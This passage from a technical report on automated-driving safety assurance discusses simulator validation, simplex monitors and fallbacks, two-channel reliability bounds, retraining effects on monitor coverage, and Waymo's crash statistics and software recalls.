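√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088.

About 83 per cent of a bell curve with this centre and width lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The confidence is therefore 0.83, and the simulator fails. Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the tester runs more simulations, and after that improves the simulator:

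| Simulated test | Near misses | Rate | Confidence of agreement within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator, 2,000 scenarios | 45 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Original simulator, 4,000 scenarios | 102 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| Improved simulator, 2,000 scenarios | 58 | 2.90% | just over 0.95 |

In the second row, the confidence rises mainly because the simulated rate happens to move closer to the road rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25 per cent, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only to 0.84, and an unlimited number of runs only to 0.85, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

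The tester now runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.69 to 2.98 per cent. That interval applies only to the simulator. With a tolerance of 0.02, the road rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 4.8 per cent.

### Why the test weakens when failures are rare

Suppose the assessor cares about crashes instead of near misses, and the true pfs on the road is one in a million. The 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and the 2,000 simulated ones probably won't either. If neither set does, both estimates and the standard error are zero, and the formula gives a confidence of 100 per cent. A simulator in which the vehicle could never crash would also pass.

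Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bell-curve approximation breaks down for rare failures, and that a simulator may pass because it happens to be wrong in the same direction as a small road sample. They regard failing the test as a good sign that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unrepresentative, but passing as much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. To show that a simulator is faithful, they would combine the statistics with evidence about its physical models and how carefully its developers built it, but they leave the method to future work.

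A smaller ε does not solve the problem. Seeing 30 crashes on the road would take about 30 million scenarios, and a tester with that much road data could estimate the pfs without a simulator. Importance sampling cannot reduce the amount of road data needed, because testers cannot deliberately make public traffic more dangerous.

A simulator can also match the overall crash rate on the road but get the types of crash wrong, for example by producing too many rear-end crashes and too few collisions with pedestrians. Zhao and colleagues add that missing a real hazard, which can kill someone, is worse than simulating a crash that would never happen on the road, which wastes an engineer's time.

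### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching tests in four ways. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, which had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks:

- Everything was simulated.
- The real car moved, but its driving software received simulated sensor data.
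- The real car moved and used its own sensors, with virtual obstacles inserted into the data.
- Everything was real.

Full simulation understated how much the real runs varied. Using the real car's movements helped, but only the tests with real sensor data and virtual obstacles reproduced the failures of the real system. Differences in sensor data affected the car's driving more than differences in its movement.

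This matters for the Autoware study because Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of all other vehicles. The crash rate they report therefore excludes perception errors, which were the larger source of error for the model car. They name the gap between simulation and reality as one of their most significant challenges. The model car was driven indoors, without rain, oncoming headlights or dense traffic, so the experiment cannot show how large the gap would be for a full-size vehicle.

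*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and real driving. Some of the earlier work it cites found that failures in simulation only partly carried over to the physical vehicle, or that different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Of the 235 studies, 76 per cent proposed ways to narrow the gap. Only 61 reported measurements in more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those do not establish which differences between simulation and reality turn a pass into a fail. More realistic camera images may therefore do little to make a simulated crash rate more accurate.

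Newer simulators generate traffic or sensor data with models learned from recordings. The simulated human drivers in the Autoware study crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. These rates are close, but the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted the probabilities of such errors to make the mix of crash types match real data. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, and Liu and colleagues do not report a road crash rate for Autoware that would show whether the simulator predicts Autoware's failures.

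Simulated drivers can also crash too easily. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), people in real crashes usually notice the danger and try to brake or swerve. Existing simulators of dangerous traffic often omit this emergency response, so their drivers collide more aggressively than real ones would. The paper's simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

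Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* described similar limits for sensor data. Lighting and shadows take substantial resources to reproduce. Some discussed 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from recorded images, but said it still has trouble with reflections, materials and objects that change shape. They also said that the neural network on the road can differ from the one tested, because engineers may compress it to fit the car's computer. Developers repeat simulation tests after such changes.

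### What ISO/PAS 34506 asks of a simulator

On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment for automated driving. It covers open-loop tests, in which the driving software processes a fixed series of inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which the software's actions change what happens next. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026) reports that the standard qualifies an environment at three levels: how it performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it.

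Assessing a simulator's development and use as well as its performance fits the argument of Zhao and colleagues that matching results are not enough. It also takes into account that a simulator can be good enough for one purpose but not another. For example, a simulator with accurate vehicle motion but crude camera images might be suitable for testing a braking controller but not a pedestrian detector.

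The standard does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those for a sensor or the vehicle's motion, so a developer who relies on a simulated lidar in fog needs separate evidence that the lidar model is right. It also does not cover the driving system's performance, so a qualified environment can still show that a vehicle is unsafe. New UN rules require evidence that tests are credible. Manufacturers can use a qualification to support that evidence, but it does not replace the rules' own requirements.

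Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, welcomed it and told Highways News that Wayve hoped it would be extended to the latest simulation methods. This suggests the standard does not yet fully cover them.

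## How much can a monitor add to incomplete test evidence?

Better simulation improves the estimate only for scenarios that testers have thought to run. In other scenarios, a simplex vehicle still has its monitor and fallback, which may prevent a crash when the learned controller fails.

Take the earlier vehicle whose tests cover 99 per cent of driving. Assuming that the controller fails in every uncovered scenario put the upper bound on the pfs at about 10⁻². Now suppose that the monitor and fallback together miss only 1 in 1,000 of those failures. The uncovered share then contributes

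0.01 × 1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵,

a thousand times less. For the whole ODD, the sum over logical scenarios becomes

pfs = Σ Opᵢ × [θᵢmᵢ + (1 − θᵢ)nᵢ].

Opᵢ is still the share of driving in logical scenario i, and θᵢ is now the chance that the learned controller would fail there on its own. The protection fails to prevent such a failure with probability mᵢ. With probability nᵢ, it causes a failure that the controller would have avoided, for example by braking hard when another vehicle is close behind.

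### Where could "1 in 1,000" come from?

By the rule of three, a tester could support this figure by drawing 3,000 controller failures at random from the uncovered scenarios and showing that the monitor and fallback handled them all. But a tester who could draw those scenarios could also test the controller in them, so they would no longer be uncovered.

Testers can produce failures faster by injecting them, as Bansal and colleagues did when they simulated missed obstacles. But they can only inject failures into scenarios they already have, so a monitor that stops the car in 3,000 clear-weather runs may still fail on a snow-covered road.

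A proof extends to untested scenarios. As long as its premises about the sensors, the vehicle, the traffic and the fallback hold, m is zero whatever the controller does. In these scenarios, m is therefore at most the chance that some premise is false when the controller fails. That chance may well be higher than in ordinary driving, because some conditions that are rare in test data, such as heavy snow, also degrade lidar.

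### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios. Multiplying the rates gives one joint failure per million scenarios, which is correct only if the two fail independently.

Let 1 per cent of scenarios involve dense fog. The controller fails in a tenth of these, the monitor fails in a tenth of these, and neither ever fails in clear weather. Each still has an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but they fail together in

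0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of all scenarios. That is 100 times more often than the simple product, even though the example treats their failures as independent once the car is in fog.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two components, or "channels", A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(d_A, d_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates, and d_A and d_B are the chances of failure in each scenario. The covariance measures how much those chances rise and fall together. In the fog example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 99 per cent of the total. Engineers seldom know the covariance, and testing each channel separately does not reveal it.

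Using two different channels still helps. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experiments with conventional software, in which pairing differently built programs cut the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. With that reduction, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 scenarios would fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000. A particular pair can be much better or worse than the average.

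Safety arguments often assume independence. In *SafeDSE* (2026), which covers standard safety architectures, the argument for pairing a "doer" with a different "checker" assumes that the checker does not reproduce a systematic fault in the doer. This still has to be shown for the actual pair.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood worked on this problem in the early 1990s, when the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain needed a safety assessment. The plant's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected to show it was free of faults. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands (events that require a shutdown). The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

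Littlewood and Rushby propose describing the simple channel by the probability that it is *imperfect*, instead of by a failure rate. A channel is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

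1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The chance of system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
4. B's developers either left a fault in it or did not, and today's demand cannot change that. If A fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, but B is no more likely to contain a fault.
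5. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

If the controller fails in one scenario in 10,000, and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

This figure is an average over two possibilities, because every car in a fleet runs the same monitor software. There is a 99 per cent chance that the monitor catches every failure in every car, and a 1 per cent chance that it contains a fault. In the worst case, a fault would mean that each car fails at a rate of once in 10,000 scenarios.

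The 10⁻⁴ also has to account for failures in the uncovered scenarios. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing from the operational profile feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, which takes about 30,000 scenarios without a failure. An assessor who has only a coverage score, and assumes that the controller always fails in the uncovered 1 per cent, has to use 10⁻² instead. The bound is then 10⁻⁴, and lowering it to 10⁻⁵ requires a monitor with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect.

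### What the result assumes

A channel that has been proved correct may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim, and the developers would have to replace the channel.

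Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the controller fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such common causes with an extra term, C, and assume that the system always fails if one exists:

P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, cautious value for C. British nuclear assessors do not accept claims that common-cause failures are rarer than this. With the same controller and monitor as before, the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and about nine-tenths of it comes from C. Making the controller ten times more reliable would lower the bound only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

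A different method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C by letting the assessor "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The method puts no limit on the failure rate if the remaining 15 per cent doubt turns out to be justified.

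Littlewood and Rushby replace C with a term for failures in shared parts, such as sensors, when one channel constantly controls a machine while a monitor watches it, as in a simplex vehicle. Their bound counts an alarm as a success and leaves recovery to a larger system, so it does not include the chance that a car's recovery manoeuvre fails.

*Race to Recovery* (2026) gives an idea of how often that could happen in hard cases. In simulation, Stanley, a classical steering controller, recovered the car from 38 of 294 difficult starting states. It rarely succeeded unless the car was already rotating out of its skid. The best learned controller recovered the car from 109, but using it as the fallback would put a second neural network where the design needs a trusted controller. A good monitor would try to intervene before the car reached such states.

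### Needless alarms have their own bound

A monitor's missed alarms matter only when the controller fails, whereas a needless alarm can come at any time. The controller's reliability therefore does nothing to reduce the rate of needless alarms. Littlewood and Rushby bound that rate by

M₂ + f × p_B2,

where M₂ is the rate due to shared parts, p_B2 is the chance that the monitor has any fault that causes needless alarms, and f is how often it would raise them if it did.

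If needless alarms are harmful, p_B2 may have to be as low as one in a million, while 1 in 1,000 is often enough for missed alarms. Failure-free testing of the monitor can relax this requirement by showing that f is small. A milder response can also relax it. A mistaken warning to a pilot does little harm, but a car that brakes fully on a motorway may be hit from behind.

Even a monitor that works exactly as specified can raise a dangerous alarm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data link had failed. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while.

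### Which parts of a car could be perfect?

Littlewood and Rushby conclude from cases like Flight 903 that perfection is the wrong standard for how well a monitor's measurements match what is actually happening. The match is better in some situations than in others, so it has a failure rate, whereas a fault in the switching program is either present in every situation or absent from all of them.

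A program that compares a stopping distance with a gap can be short enough for engineers to prove every line correct, so a small probability of imperfection is plausible. Engineers can't make that claim for a learned detector already known to miss pedestrians, because one dangerous miss makes it imperfect. A lidar check without a neural network comes closer, but its proof doesn't hold in dense fog. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise limit the product rule to special cases where one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

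The "1 in 1,000" therefore has to cover at least three kinds of failure. With invented but not extreme numbers for the uncovered 1 per cent of driving, the sum might look like this:

| How the protection fails | Chance when the controller fails | Contribution to pfs |
|---|---|---|
| Switching program contains a fault | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sensors mislead the monitor | 2% | 20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fallback cannot rescue the car | 1% | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |

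The total is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 30 times better than no protection but 31 times worse than the original 10⁻⁵. Proving the switching program correct supports only the number in the top row. The other numbers depend on how often fog, ice or an unexpected manoeuvre coincides with a controller failure.

### A better controller can make the monitor less effective

If m depends on which failures the controller produces, retraining the controller can change m. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. Their controller was a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that mapped sensor data directly to driving commands. They saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training.

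The monitor stayed the same throughout. It used lidar and no machine learning, tracked objects over two consecutive measurements, and braked when the car got too close to an object ahead, given their relative speed.

Each version drove the same 2,400 trips, 600 at each of four traffic levels, until it crashed or arrived. For each crash, the researchers replayed the trip exactly and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds. They could then count how many of the controller's crashes it prevented, a share they call the monitor's coverage. C2 and C5 were the two safest versions without the monitor:

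| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Crashes prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles, 30 pedestrians | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

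The extra training made the controller safer at every traffic level, but made the complete vehicle less safe. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and reused it for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

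A monitor's coverage can fall without making the vehicle less safe. Suppose a controller would cause 100 crashes without a monitor, and the monitor prevents 75 of them. If retraining eliminates 40 of the preventable crashes and changes nothing else, the monitor prevents 35 of the remaining 60. Its coverage drops from 75 to 58 per cent, but the vehicle still has 25 crashes. The vehicle crashes more only if the retrained controller causes more of the crashes that the monitor cannot prevent, as C5 did.

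With up to 600 crashes per traffic level, the falls in coverage are too large to be due to chance, though the 4 per cent rise in the top row could be. The monitor also made every version of the controller safer, and the vehicle with C5 crashed less often than the one with C1. All the versions drove very badly, and C5 crashed every two to three kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore say the result proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is in real vehicles. No published experiment seems to have repeated the comparison with a competent driving system.

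They also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would strengthen the effect. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex does something similar by penalising commands that its monitor would reject. This teaches the network to avoid failures that the monitor can catch, so a larger share of the remaining failures may be ones the monitor can't catch.

### What carries over after a software update

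The proof for the switching program, the brake tests, and the measurements of what the lidar can detect at a given distance and in given weather all remain valid after retraining. However, retraining can change the share of controller failures that the protection prevents and the rate of false alarms. In Terrosi and colleagues' two settings with twice the vehicles, the false-alarm rate doubled between C1 and C5, to 0.8 per cent of time steps. At ten steps per second, that is about one false alarm every 12 seconds.

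Replaying a library of old failures is a useful check that the monitor still works, but the new controller may fail in other ways. To show again that the protection prevents at least 99.9 per cent of failures, the tester needs about 3,000 failures of the new controller, and the protection must prevent every one. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the whole architecture every time the learned component changes, which is much more work than assessing the controller and the monitor separately.

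Statistical methods might reduce this work, but only if the assessor has good reason to think the update did no harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count retraining as a change of context, like a move from winter to summer, but they analyse only changes in driving conditions and leave software updates to future work. For an update, the assessor would need confidence that the whole vehicle, not just its controller, is no worse than before. Evidence that C5 was a safer controller than C2 would have been misleading at all four traffic levels.

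### Layers of evidence, and what they share

Neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so many researchers recommend combining them. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the system runs. They want several layers of defence, so that no single failure can cause an accident, and an explicit argument that the system is safe. They consider testing insufficient because engineers also need to understand how the system works and how it fails.

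They accept that a guard for perception may itself need machine learning, but they want it to differ from the main software and be demonstrably more reliable. In the earlier *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they see no feasible way to validate that machine-learning components fail independently, partly because some situations are hard for all of them.

Zheng and colleagues propose a way to connect testing, formal verification and runtime monitoring. Tests show how the system fails and help set the monitor's thresholds. Formal verification produces the monitor and the limits it enforces, and if a test breaks a verified assumption, engineers correct the assumption. Each learned component also has a written contract listing the conditions, such as sensor quality and weather, under which its output should be reliable. If those conditions do not hold, the component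 should report "unknown" instead of guessing. Engineers would update the contracts along with the model. Zheng and colleagues list combining these kinds of evidence into one conclusion as one of the open problems.

Their proposal also creates a possible common cause of failure, because testing, verification and monitoring would all use the same "symbolic world model", an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle and how they relate to one another. Sharing the model makes the evidence easier to connect. But if the model cannot represent a person trapped under the car, as in the 2023 Cruise crash, the testers will not generate that scenario, the proof will not cover it and the monitor will not check for it. The independence rule in *Synergistic Simplex* has a similar gap, because it allows two functions to depend on the same source.

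Suppose three layers each miss 1 in 100 dangerous situations. If they failed independently, all three would miss the same situation only once in a million. But if they share a blind spot that covers 1 in 10,000 dangerous situations, all three will miss at least that many, which is 100 times as many. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely change that rate.

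## What has driving on public roads shown?

Commercial robotaxis put a competent learned driver in ordinary traffic, which most monitor experiments do not. Waymo's fleet has covered hundreds of millions of miles with a good crash record. But that record reflects the whole service, including its maps, remote staff and decisions about where and when to drive, so it does not show how much of the safety comes from a monitor.

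### Which vehicles check a learned driver?

Several companies have described a separate check on their learned software. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a design close to simplex for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned model and a conventional driving program run in parallel, and an evaluator gives control to the conventional program when confidence in the learned model is too low. Mobileye's design has a primary system, a "guardian" that checks whether the primary's output is valid, and a fallback. Zoox's robotaxi has a separate collision-avoidance system that checks its path for obstacles, and Waymo has described an onboard layer that validates the trajectories its learned model generates.

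These descriptions name the parts but give no measured miss rate for the checker and no proof about the switching software in the cars. Mobileye has published the most, because anyone can check its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formulas. The formulas don't show how reliably a car measures the distances they use.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers on its safety data hub. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below follow from its published rates:

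| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 245 | 95% | 91–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83–99% |

The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they leave out any error in it. All four outcomes count crashes regardless of fault, and the injury outcomes include crashes that hurt anyone, inside or outside the car. The last row counts crashes for which the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

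The human baseline comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, the researchers weight each district by how much Waymo drives there. They also raise the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent instead of 82.

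A later update reported 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 271 million miles, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported that the reduction in serious crashes had risen slightly, to 95 per cent.

This mileage is enough to settle the comparison for injuries and airbag deployments, and to settle it fairly clearly for serious crashes in all five areas combined. It is also enough to settle it for serious crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles individually. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo had 2 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 29. Waymo has driven too few miles in Austin and the Atlanta area to settle the comparison there. The hub lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for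 the Atlanta area because Waymo had none, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 in the same 5.4 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 29 per cent chance of having none.

The evidence on deaths is also inconclusive. Waymo includes them in the serious category and gives no separate result because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate used in the RAND study, it would need 275 million miles without a death. Waymo also cites its reconstruction of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. However, reconstructions of human crashes do not cover new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause, such as the Cruise dragging.

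The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

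On Waymo's hub, San Francisco has the *largest* reduction in injury crashes of the five areas, at 90 per cent. The two studies count different crashes, so both can be right. But the hub's injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 7.25 per million miles, three times the rate for Los Angeles. With the Los Angeles baseline, Waymo's San Francisco reduction would be 71 per cent. Waymo would still do better than human drivers, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the baseline researchers choose.

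### Koopman's objections and the replies

Philip Koopman, who helped propose the micro-ODD, thinks such comparisons are weaker evidence than companies suggest. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he argues that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, and that human crash rates vary too much to give a firm baseline.

On software, Waymo replies that most of the data comes from recent versions because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Studies of automatic emergency braking also pool many versions, and even several manufacturers. These are fair reasons to use an average, but an average can hide a bad release. One Waymo release, discussed below, was in wide use for about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Over 14 million miles, human drivers would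 have had about three serious crashes. If Waymo had none, that would be only weak evidence that the release was better than a human driver. Counting injury crashes of any severity would give an answer sooner, because human drivers would have had about 55.

New cities raise a similar problem, because Waymo limits its statistical claim to the areas where it already operates. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because it had too few miles there. None of the cities in the current data has much snow. Waymo expects similar results elsewhere because it applies the same approval process before each launch. That is a reason for confidence in the process, but crash data cannot test the expectation until the cars have driven in those places. Koopman expects it to take years to learn the net effect at scale, and adds that Waymo's results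 do not apply to other companies.

The driving record also depends on remote staff. A robotaxi can request human help interpreting a scene, but Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car must first detect that it needs help. Waymo answers that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that an outside auditor has approved the programme. That answer is sufficient for a study of the whole service, but the crash rate then holds only while enough staff are available and give correct answers, which a monitor on the car cannot ensure.

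Waymo's researchers accept that they cannot adjust the baseline for everything. They lack hourly mileage data, for example, so they cannot account for the greater danger of driving late at night. They compare the cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because they want to know how the cars change existing traffic. In a stricter comparison, made with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the latest model years, which tend to have better safety equipment.

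Empty cars could also lower the injury figures without being any safer, because nobody inside can be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). On this point, Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes.

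Scanlon, who co-wrote the Waymo studies, acknowledges that for some technologies only the developer holds the necessary data, and calls for more peer-reviewed and independent research. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that companies also report their data differently, so there is no common measure for comparing them.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's software has driven the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes on roads and in simulation combined. It still mishandled several types of situation, including stopped school buses, which American drivers encounter every school day. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other vehicles must stop and wait.

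Waymo's cars usually stopped for school buses, but sometimes drove on when they should have kept waiting. The company's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, traces this error to a software release of 20 August 2025 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature for not blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road.

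Each function had a sensible purpose, and the fault lay in how they interacted. A test set could cover the prediction software and the priority-vehicle feature separately without including this combination.

Fleet monitoring identified the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, which helps to explain why the behaviour could escape notice before release. The company knew of no collisions, so none of these events added to the crash statistics.

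A monitor that checks stopping distances would not have intervened. According to the filing, the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout, and the path past the bus was clear. A monitor with the rule "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" could have kept the car waiting, but only if it recognised the arm reliably, which is again a task for learned perception.

The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the National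 Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

In simplex terms, the January car did what a monitor should. It detected its own uncertainty, stopped, and passed the decision to a fallback that could reasonably be trusted, but the fallback made the wrong decision.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall's effectiveness on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the reports cover about two months before it and nearly a year after it. But the later incidents show that the situation remained unsolved a year after engineers had found a cause, written a remedy and validated it.

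### Closed freeways and a flooded road

A second series of failures involved freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

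A check against a list of planned closures could have caught the Phoenix cases. The Bay Area cases are harder to catch, because a lidar check like the one in Perception Simplex would classify a gap between two cones as free space. Such a monitor would brake for a truck parked further on, but it would not detect that the empty lane is closed. The cases also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars that run the same software can all fail at the same closure, so failures within a fleet are not independent.

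Waymo's June remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities, made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and gave remote staff more ability to help. But in November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three more cars in construction zones near Burlingame and one that tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and concerned closed lanes and cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo was still developing the closed-lane remedy and said that no collisions or injuries had resulted.

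The crash comparison on Waymo's hub offers no reassurance about any of this, because it excludes freeways.

In a third case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, identified the water as possibly impassable, slowed down, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this behaviour. A monitor would have needed only a rule that made the car stop, not better perception. The designer would have had to list deep water as an unsafe state beforehand, which a proof about collisions with solid obstacles does not require.

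Waymo first narrowed the ODD. The same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from high-speed roads that were likely to flood, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

### Why the record cannot isolate the monitor

Crash statistics include only the failures that no layer of protection stopped. Suppose one vehicle has a learned controller that would fail in one scenario in 10,000, and a monitor and fallback that prevent 99 of every 100 failures. Another has a controller that would fail in one scenario in a million, and a monitor that prevents none of its failures. Both vehicles would fail once in a million scenarios, so their fleet records would look the same.

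The two vehicles would differ in a situation that neither controller can handle. If the first vehicle's protection worked as well there as elsewhere, that vehicle would fail one time in 100, and the second would fail every time. Designers want a monitor for this case, and a good average gives almost no information about it.

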